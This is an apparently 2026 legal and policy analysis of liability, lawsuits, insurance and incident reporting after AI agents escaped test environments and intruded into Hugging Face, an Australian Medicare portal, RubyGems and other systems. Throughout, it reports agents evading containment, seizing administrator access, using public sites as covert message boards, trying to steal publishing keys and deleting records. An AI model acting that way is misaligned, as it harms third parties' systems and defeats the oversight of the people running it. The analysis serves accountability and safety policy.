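Section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's computer crime law, applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. Other parts of the section cover copying data, disrupting services and introducing harmful code. The system's owner can sue for damage or loss even if it falls below the CFAA's $5,000 minimum.

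Section 502's phrase "causes to be accessed" fits an accidental intrusion better than the federal wording does. A prosecutor would need to show only that OpenAI knowingly caused the entry into Hugging Face, not that OpenAI itself entered. Amazon also brought a claim under section 502, and lost on this point for the same reason as under the CFAA. McCarthy quotes the panel as holding that the focus is still on "the person accessing or causing the access", who in that case was the shopper. When an agent has no outside user, the developer is the obvious candidate for the person who caused the access.

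Section 502's "knowingly" is also easier to prove than the CFAA's "intentionally". OpenAI knowingly started the agents, but a court would probably ask whether it knew that it was causing access to someone else's computer. California also stops civil defendants from avoiding liability solely because an AI acted autonomously, but that rule does not establish that the developer knew about the access. Section 502 is a better route than the CFAA against a developer that has seen the same thing happen before, but only slightly better against one that has not.

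### Britain and Australia

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform a function with intent to secure access that they know is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI does not appear to have had this intent.

Recklessness is enough for some offences under the Act. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that the defendant knows may impair a computer, and section 3ZA, added in 2015, covers acts that cause or risk serious damage to national security, the economy or human welfare. But both apply only if the defendant knew the act was unauthorised. A developer that believed its agents were confined to a sandbox would not have known they were acting without authorisation, whatever harm they caused.

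Mishcon de Reya therefore asks whether the law should make it a crime to release, through negligence or recklessness, a system that can damage other people's computers. Such an offence would have the clear advantage of letting a jury judge decisions that people actually made, such as switching off safeguards or ignoring an alert, without having to find that the developer meant to attack the victim. The firm also notes that, after the Hugging Face incident, the next company will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences.

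An offence limited to the "release" of a model would not cover the case that prompted it, because OpenAI never released its research model, which got out during a test. Extending the offence to testing could deter people who test models for dangerous behaviour, including the AI Security Institute's staff. A workable offence would probably need to specify the precautions that make a test lawful, such as a checked network connection and someone on call to stop the test.

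Australia faces the same problem with the Medicare portal. Under section 478.1 of its Criminal Code, unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence only if the person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. But the Code makes a company's state of mind easier to prove, because a court can consider whether its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said in September that the government's taskforce would examine what it means in law to have gained unauthorised access "albeit in an unintended way", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). Any answer it reached is not public.

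### Has anyone brought a prosecution?

No criminal charge against a developer over an accidental intrusion was publicly known by early December 2026, and no prosecutor appears to have publicly declined to bring one. State authorities have mostly used other powers. California has filed a civil suit against OpenAI, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP (*Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*), and Alabama's attorney general is investigating under consumer protection law. Delaware's Department of Justice has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

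Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, directs the attorney general to prioritise Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order does not change the elements of the offence, and its wording fits people who deliberately use AI agents to hack much better than companies that lose control of their agents.

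The lack of charges is weak evidence that prosecutors consider the developers innocent. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal case, and they often don't announce it when they drop one. A first prosecution would also carry some risk for the government, because a ruling that no one intended an escaped agent's access would help developers in later cases.

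## Who compensates the third party

A criminal conviction would punish a developer, but a victim will usually have to bring a civil claim to recover its costs. Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, and by early December 2026 no other organisation whose systems an agent entered was publicly known to have done so. A legal non-profit and the attorneys general of Florida and California have gone to court, but Hugging Face is unlikely to receive any money from their cases.

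Hugging Face's known losses are modest. Its security team spent two weeks dealing with the aftermath, according to an account of California's lawsuit in Volny's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, and nobody has published what that time cost. But the same legal rules would apply if an agent closed a hospital.

### Negligence

A third party suing a company for negligence has to prove that the company owed it a duty of care, that the company breached this duty by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused a loss for which the law allows compensation.

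Duty is probably the easiest of these to prove in California. Civil Code section 1714(a), as summarised in a California Legislature bill analysis, makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". A developer that runs hacking agents on machines with a route to the internet creates the danger itself, so its duty is clearer than that of a company that failed to stop someone else's hacking.

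In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough formula for deciding whether a defendant has breached a duty of care. A defendant should take a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that delaying a test for a week would cost a developer $200,000, and going ahead carries a 10 per cent chance of a $5 million intrusion. The expected loss is $500,000, so going ahead would be careless. Courts seldom have such exact figures, and they also consider what careful companies in the same business do. The voluntary practices that US agencies issued in October may become evidence of what careful companies do, but they came too late for the July test.

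Causation is fairly simple in the Hugging Face case, since the break-in would not have happened if OpenAI had contained its agents. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face's security was careless. In California, such carelessness would reduce Hugging Face's compensation in proportion to its share of the fault but would not defeat the claim.

#### Earlier warnings

A company is not negligent for failing to prevent something it could not reasonably have foreseen. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

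OpenAI's best defense is that the agents got out through a new flaw after its staff had repaired the package store. This is reasonable, but a claimant generally has to show only that the defendant could have foreseen this kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. After agents had reached the internet once, another escape was foreseeable.

The earlier warnings matter more in a negligence claim than in a criminal case, because negligence depends on what a careful company would have known. Poor communication between teams is therefore little excuse, and may itself be evidence of carelessness.

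#### Purely financial loss

The hardest question is which losses the third party can recover. American courts generally refuse compensation in negligence for financial loss that does not follow from an injury to the claimant or damage to its property. When a gas storage site near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months, residents moved away and local businesses lost customers. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence. The court was concerned that there would be no sensible place to limit liability, because each business that loses income also spends less at others.

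The rule affects some victims of AI agents more than others. The company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted could argue that it suffered property damage, although courts disagree about whether electronic data counts as property for this purpose. Hugging Face mostly lost staff time, but it could point to the changes agents made on its servers. Programmers who could not open RubyGems accounts for four days in May would almost certainly recover nothing.

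California makes an exception when the defendant and the claimant have a special relationship. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), the court let a restaurant sue a builder whose slow work for the landlord had disrupted the restaurant's business. An agent that picks a stranger's server creates no such relationship. But OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so Hugging Face might have a contract claim if its terms of service forbid such conduct. A contract claim does not usually require proof of carelessness, but terms of service often limit damages.

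### Blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred developers sued in the state from arguing in their defense that their AI acted on its own. The rule, added by Assembly Bill 316, applies to any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers a testing firm as well as a developer. The bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had chatbots in mind more than hacking. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she cites cases in which AI "coaxed children into self-harm".

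The rule bars OpenAI from arguing, as it otherwise might have, that the agents' own decisions broke the chain of causation between its carelessness and the harm, as a stranger's unexpected crime sometimes does. But the section expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that somebody else was at fault. *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, published on Mondaq, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

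The forbidden argument may be hard to separate from the permitted ones in practice. OpenAI cannot argue that it is blameless because the agents chose to attack Hugging Face, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen that choice. Both arguments rest on the same chains of thought. A court will probably have to admit evidence of surprising behaviour on the question of foreseeability, but refuse to treat an agent's independence as an excuse in itself. The claimant must still prove every other part of its case, so section 1714.46 would not help Hugging Face with the rule on financial loss.

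### Other civil claims

The table sets out the main alternatives to negligence in California.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal computer crime law (CFAA) | An offence under the Act and a qualifying kind of harm | Intentional access | Compensation, injunction |
| State computer crime law (section 502) | Knowing access without permission, and damage or loss | Knowledge | Compensation, injunction |
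| Product liability | A defective product that caused injury or property damage | Nobody sold the research model | Compensation |
| Public nuisance | Unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public | A private claimant needs a special injury of its own | Removal of the hazard, sometimes at the defendant's expense |
| Unfair competition | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | No ordinary damages | Injunction, return of money; penalties if the state sues |

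Section 502 fits Hugging Face's losses best. It lets the owner of a computer system recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, so the claim avoids the rule on financial loss. Proving knowledge is still the obstacle.

Product liability helps claimants because they must prove only that a defect caused the harm, not that the company was careless. But it applies to products that a company puts on the market, and OpenAI never put its internal research model on the market. OpenAI does sell GPT-5.6 Sol, though not in the unfiltered form that it tested. A claim would be much stronger if an agent that a customer had bought broke into a stranger's system while doing ordinary work. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a case in which a plaintiff from Hawaii accuses OpenAI of selling "defectively designed products", but that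 case is not about intrusions.

Public nuisance began as a remedy for hazards such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. States have since tried to extend it to products, with mixed results. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld an order requiring paint companies to fund the removal of lead paint from older homes, and the companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. Even a successful claim pays mainly for removing the hazard.

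### The three lawsuits

#### Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29. The group alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing access to them, and it cites section 1714.46 to preempt the defence that the agents acted alone. It argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

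LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires private claimants to have lost money or property. It does not claim that an agent hacked it. In its complaint, LASST says that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators and the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A 2023 case against the insurer Aetna gives this argument some support. California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue if it spends resources countering a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided that the spending was not for the lawsuit. LASST's use of section 1714.46 is more doubtful, because the section concerns harm to the plaintiff, and OpenAI could argue that its agents did not harm LASST.

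The suit seeks no damages. It asks for orders that include a ban on OpenAI "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents. The ban would do little to prevent accidents, since OpenAI says it did not know what its agents were doing at Hugging Face. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, the group also wants changes to what it calls unsafe development practices. Those changes could be more useful than the ban.

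OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling was publicly known by early December.

Hugging Face has not joined the case. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said he went ahead with the suit after Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action and Nvidia agreed to buy the company (California Political Review, *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, 2026). He also cited "structural reasons" for the company's inaction. Nvidia sells chips to the AI industry, so commercial ties may be one of these reasons, but a modest loss and the cost of litigation would also explain the inaction.

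#### Florida

Florida's case began before the Hugging Face intrusion. Attorney General James Uthmeier sued several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman on June 1 under the state's consumer protection law, alleging that they had hidden ChatGPT's dangers, particularly to children. On September 28, he asked the court for a temporary injunction and cited the agents' intrusions as further evidence. In the motion, as quoted by the National Law Review, he alleged that the number of intrusions had risen to "several dozen".

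Among other things, Uthmeier wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, he argues that the consumer statute lets the state obtain an injunction without proving irreparable harm, which is usually required. The intrusions are hard to fit into a consumer case because the Hugging Face agents were not a service offered to anyone in Florida. They are more relevant to the allegation that OpenAI misrepresented its technology as safe.

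OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only with additional safeguards, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The judge had not yet ruled on the motion in late September, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

#### California

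California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco on November 16. He alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, including misleading statements about the safety of OpenAI's tests. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

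The complaint alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if this is accurate, not every loss of control is an intrusion. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the incidents. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the complaint describes the company's answers to subpoenas as mostly public information and "self-serving blog posts".

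The state is seeking an injunction, removal of the alleged nuisance, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted the 80 losses of control, or about $44 million if it counted the roughly 17,600 hostile actions at Hugging Face. Civil penalties go to public funds, so neither sum would compensate Hugging Face.

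OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. This is a fair objection to selective enforcement, since other developers have disclosed similar failures, but it is a weak defence against the claims. No court had ruled on the allegations at the time of the report.

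### Dividing a loss among four parties

An intrusion may involve several careless organisations. Suppose a developer hires a testing firm to measure a model's hacking ability, and the firm mistakenly leaves the test connected to the internet. The model finds an exposed administrator account at a cloud service, takes it over, and uses it to enter a manufacturer's network and delete records. Repairs and lost production cost the manufacturer $1 million.

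Suppose a California court accepts the deletion as property damage and finds all four organisations partly at fault. Suppose too that the contract between the developer and the testing firm caps the firm's liability to the developer at $100,000. The percentages are invented.

| Party | Mistake | Share of fault | Final cost if the victim sues the developer | Final cost if the victim sues the testing firm |
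|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Removed the model's filters without checking the test network | 40% | $650,000 | $400,000 |
| Testing firm | Connected the test to the internet and did not monitor it | 35% | $100,000 | $350,000 |
| Cloud service | Left an administrator account exposed | 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Manufacturer | Protected its network with a weak password | 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 |

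The manufacturer bears its own 20 per cent and can recover $800,000. Under California law, it can collect the full $800,000 from any one of the others, because they are jointly liable for economic losses of this kind. Whoever pays can then ask the rest for their shares.

If the manufacturer sues the developer, the developer pays $800,000. It recovers $50,000 from the cloud service, but the contract limits its recovery from the testing firm to $100,000 of the firm's $350,000 share. If the manufacturer sues the testing firm, the firm recovers $400,000 from the developer and $50,000 from the cloud service, and bears its full $350,000 share. The contract does not limit the firm's loss in this case because the manufacturer never signed it. A testing firm would therefore want the developer to promise to cover claims by outsiders as well.

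The cloud service might owe nothing, because a court could decide that it had no duty to protect a stranger from an intruder who misused one of its accounts. The other parties would then divide its share. The service could also claim compensation itself, because the agent hijacked its system too.

Section 1714.46 prevents the developer and the testing firm from blaming the agent, but each can still blame the other three parties. A claim therefore depends heavily on evidence about intermediaries. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face intrusion, including "the use of any other accounts or services", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A private claimant would need the same records to show which organisation made which mistake.

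### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, so it cannot apply to the summer's intrusions. A claimant does not have to prove carelessness. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These evidence rules would greatly help a claimant when the developer holds nearly all the records.

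But the directive would do little for Hugging Face or a government department, because only natural persons can claim under it. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but excludes property used only for business and data used for professional purposes. If a marketed agent shut down a hospital's computers and this injured a patient, the patient could claim, but the hospital would have to claim separately under national law. A developer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market, which would protect the developer of a research model that escaped during a test.

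The European Commission proposed another directive that might have helped businesses by making fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Insurance

A victim with cyber insurance may not need to sue. These policies usually pay for investigation, repairs and lost income up to a limit. The insurer can then pursue the developer in the victim's place, so the first claim against the developer may come from an insurer, even if the victim doesn't want to sue. The insurer would face the same legal obstacles as the victim.

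Whether an insurer covers a third party's losses can depend on who caused them. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or its security. An accident by a private developer's agent falls outside this exclusion, but an insurer might delay payment on a very large claim while investigators work out whether a state was responsible. Similar disputes have arisen under older policies. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after NotPetya, destructive malware that the US government blamed on Russia's military. Insurers argued that an exclusion for warlike acts applied, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023.

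The company that caused the intrusion is less certain to be insured. At the start of 2026, the organisation that drafts standard policy wording for many US insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A few insurers sell specialist AI policies, but these are mainly for products that perform badly and may not cover damage caused by an escaped research agent.

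The choice of claim can also affect whether insurance covers the harm. California does not let insurers pay for harm that the insured company caused wilfully, so a claimant that proved a deliberate intrusion could lose access to the defendant's insurance. OpenAI could probably pay a modest judgment without insurance, but a small testing firm might not be able to.

### When a government is the victim

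A government can sue over an intrusion into its systems much as a company can. The CFAA's definition of a "person" includes government bodies, and its $5,000 minimum does not apply when the intruder damages a computer used by or for the US government in national defence or national security. A defence contractor could also rely on this exception, but either claimant would still have to prove intentional access.

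Foreign governments can also sue in American courts. British Columbia is suing OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over a school shooting, though that case doesn't involve an intrusion. Australia could in principle sue over the Medicare portal and seek the cost of investigating and repairing it. It would have more trouble recovering the wages of police and intelligence staff who helped, because American courts generally leave taxpayers to cover emergency and public safety services unless a statute provides otherwise.

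Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. A claimant has to show what the agent reached and what the damage cost, and the defendant can demand the evidence. A defence ministry might have to reveal how its network works or admit that an agent had read a particular file, and it could lose the case if it refused. Governments may therefore prefer to negotiate privately or stop buying the developer's products. State governments can use consumer protection law to seek orders and penalties without exposing a secret system. The Iowa Attorney General, who led the August letter, said that OpenAI's safety failures posed an imminent risk of substantial harm to the states in her coalition.

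### Losses that courts cannot price

Some harm to national security has no market value. If an agent copied a radar design onto a public page, a court could estimate the cost of a replacement but not the advantage a rival had gained. Other losses are large in total but small for each victim. If a malicious package led 1,000 companies to spend $3,000 each on checking their systems, the total would be $3 million, but few would hire a lawyer to recover $3,000. They could combine their claims in a class action, although differences between their systems would complicate it.

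The largest losses could exceed what a developer could pay. The White House estimated the worldwide damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. A company that expects to go bankrupt before paying in full has too little financial incentive to prevent such an accident, even if the courts work perfectly.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages in smaller AI cases where the same conduct risked an uninsurable catastrophe. A developer would then pay for part of the risk before any catastrophe occurred. But a court would need to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened, and the available tests of AI agents do not provide that estimate.

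Congress addressed a similar problem in nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Nuclear plant operators must carry insurance, and they now also share the cost of an accident when damages exceed the responsible operator's coverage. In return, the law limits their total liability. AI developers have no such scheme, so victims or taxpayers would bear any losses that a bankrupt developer could not pay for.

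## Who must be told, and how soon

Victims and security agencies cannot respond to an intrusion until they know about it. After an AI agent enters someone else's system, the agent's developer could have separate duties to tell the system's owner, a government and the public. Current law deals mainly with the duty to tell a government.

The owner of the accessed system has the most urgent need to know, because only the owner can search it for whatever the agent left behind. But data-breach laws mostly require an organisation that has lost personal data to inform the people concerned, so they generally don't oblige whoever caused the breach to tell anyone. Duties to tell the public are also limited. Listed companies must file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission within four days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting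 Mandates*. That rule did not cover OpenAI or Hugging Face in July, because neither had publicly traded shares.

### What each law requires

The table is current as of early December 2026. CIRCIA is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, a US federal law.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Mainly larger organisations in 16 critical sectors | A substantial cyber incident on their own systems | 72 hours after they reasonably believe it happened | CISA | Rule not final |
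| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
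| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | The body responsible for a critical asset | A cyber incident that affects the asset | 12 hours if it significantly disrupts the asset, otherwise 72 hours | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | In force |

The California, New York and EU laws require the AI developer to report an incident. CIRCIA and the Australian Act instead require the organisation that suffered the incident to report it, and that organisation may not know that an AI agent was involved.

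CISA proposed its CIRCIA rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. The agency missed its September 2026 target for publishing the final version and sent it to the White House budget office on October 1, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The rule was still awaiting review on November 10, when Mascellino (2026) reported on a more detailed form for voluntary reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. Until then, nobody has to report under it, and its thresholds may change.

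SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains. Its trigger is narrow. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- theft or alteration of a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
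- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

A third state law, Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first in the country to require outside safety auditors.

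### Did any law require a report on Hugging Face?

A week after OpenAI's announcement, Toner (2026) wrote in *Helen Toner: the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that no current policy on frontier models would have required anyone to alert the public "or even a government entity". Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

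She appears to be right about the United States. California officials said the incident did not meet the SB 53 threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Nobody was injured, so only the clause on deception could plausibly have applied. OpenAI's agents did get around its controls, but the independent investigators found little sign that the agents meant to deceive people. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien think the incident also fell below the New York and Illinois thresholds. They add that these laws require "little more than a summary" even when a developer has to report.

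CIRCIA would have helped somewhat if its rule had been in force. Hugging Face might have had to report, depending on its size and how the final rule defines the information technology sector. If the 72-hour reporting period had started on July 13, when Hugging Face shut the agents out, the report would have been due on July 16, the same day it told the public. OpenAI might also have had to report, because its agents took administrator control of one of its clusters on July 19, though it could have argued that they were not intruders there.

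Toner's claim is probably wrong about Europe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. If the five days ran from July 19, when OpenAI noticed the attacks on its own systems, the deadline was July 24.

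OpenAI seems to have met it. EU officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public heard, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*.

The European duty also has weaknesses. It applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The publicly sold GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, but a future incident might involve only an internal model. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

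Companies also have to judge for themselves which incidents are serious enough to report. A Commission spokesman confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about DSEwiki, the German site that agents used as a message board. Researchers counted 14,666 edits there by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). But OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, which notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The RubyGems case seems at least as serious, since the agents there tried to steal programmers' publishing keys.

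No European rule required OpenAI to tell the public, so that part of Toner's claim is true in Europe too. Until August 2, when its enforcement powers began, the European Commission also could not fine a developer for staying silent.

### The Medicare case

None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. Most of SB 53 did not apply because the break-in injured nobody. It is doubtful whether the EU duty applied, because OpenAI used an experimental internal model and the victim was outside Europe.

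Australia's own Act covers listed kinds of asset, such as electricity networks and major hospitals, and a portal for aggregate statistics is not obviously one of them. If it were, Services Australia would have had to report the breach, but only after learning of it. The agency informed the ASD on September 15, three or four days after its staff opened OpenAI's email, so it might have narrowly missed a 72-hour deadline. OpenAI's four weeks of silence before that email would not have violated the Act. Australia has since announced that it will require AI companies to report such breaches.

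### Late detection and late disclosure

A developer may be late to warn the victim of an intrusion because it did not notice the intrusion at first, or because it noticed and waited. The table separates these two delays for three cases. The dates come from the companies and, for the police tip, from TechRadar and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

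| Case | Event to detection by the developer | Detection to contact with the affected body | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days | 84 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | Roughly a week | About 11 weeks |

TechRadar also reports that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. That figure does not show when Google first noticed the breaches.

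Reporting deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, so they shorten only the delay between learning of it and reporting it. A 72-hour deadline for telling the victim would have cut the total delay in the Medicare case from 84 days to about 58. It would have made little difference in Philadelphia, where police complained of a delay of roughly two months, because Anthropic was unaware of the tip for nearly all that time.

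Evidence can disappear before a victim is told. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. After an 84-day delay, a victim with that policy would have had less than a week to save its records of the incident. After Google's four-month delay, those records would already have been deleted.

Monitoring is the remedy for late detection. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would probably do more for victims than a shorter deadline. It would not help with a case like Philadelphia, where the model did not get past any security, unless the wording also covered other unauthorised contact with outsiders.

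### The voluntary practices of October 2026

The last three of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover affected parties, government and the public.

Under Practice 8, the developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, even if they were not the final target. In July, this would have included the Modal customer whose application the agents used as a base. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that the developer should share timelines and transcripts with the victim's security staff. Under another practice, developers should set up a channel for outsiders to report problems to them.

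Under Practice 9, a developer should first meet its legal duties, including any required reports to CISA. It should then voluntarily send information about control incidents and near-misses to two AI security centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. The agencies want these reports to explain the unsanctioned action, its cause and which system the agent compromised.

Near-misses are the most useful addition to what developers must report. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the package store as a message board. If OpenAI had told NIST and the NSA then, the agencies could have asked other developers to look for the same behaviour about six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

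According to The Vanguard USA, Practice 10 recommends telling the public as early as feasible, "where appropriate". This wording leaves the timing largely to the developer.

Hoefer reports that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but a task force's announcement cannot create a legal duty. The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to alert the government.

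### The debate on mandatory reporting

#### Earlier warning and comparable data

Supporters of a legal duty to report incidents argue that voluntary disclosure depends too much on whether someone outside the company has noticed them. The Center for a New American Security's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) cites Ryan Greenblatt's point that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm third parties than those that stay inside their own systems. An OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally. The public record may therefore overstate the share of incidents that reach outsiders and understate how often agents misbehave.

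A quick report can also limit the damage. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate emergency containment. This would have made little difference at Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion before OpenAI knew of it. A quick report would help more if an agent were still active in several organisations.

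Comparable reports would show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. Hoefer expects insurers, courts and standards bodies to use them too. Each developer now chooses what to count, so readers cannot tell from the totals in press reports which company's agents gain unintended access most often.

#### Too many reports, or reports too soon

Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* warns that a narrow definition of an incident will miss threats, a broad one will create unnecessary work, and a complicated one will take up time while staff decide whether it applies. Because agents routinely try things that fail, a duty to report every blocked request could make the few important cases hard to find.

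The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against assuming that a reporting mandate can replace the ability to respond. The forum represents AI developers, which would bear the burden of a mandate, but both warnings are sensible. In the Medicare case, however, OpenAI still made an error about credentials after weeks of checking. A brief first notice followed by corrections would have served Services Australia better. CIRCIA's proposed rule works this way, with supplementary reports as new facts emerge.

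#### Lawsuits

A candid report may give plaintiffs or prosecutors evidence of what engineers knew and when. California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own admissions. In response, OpenAI's spokesperson described its "extensive and transparent effort" to understand its models' behaviour, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Other developers may conclude from the case that they should write less down.

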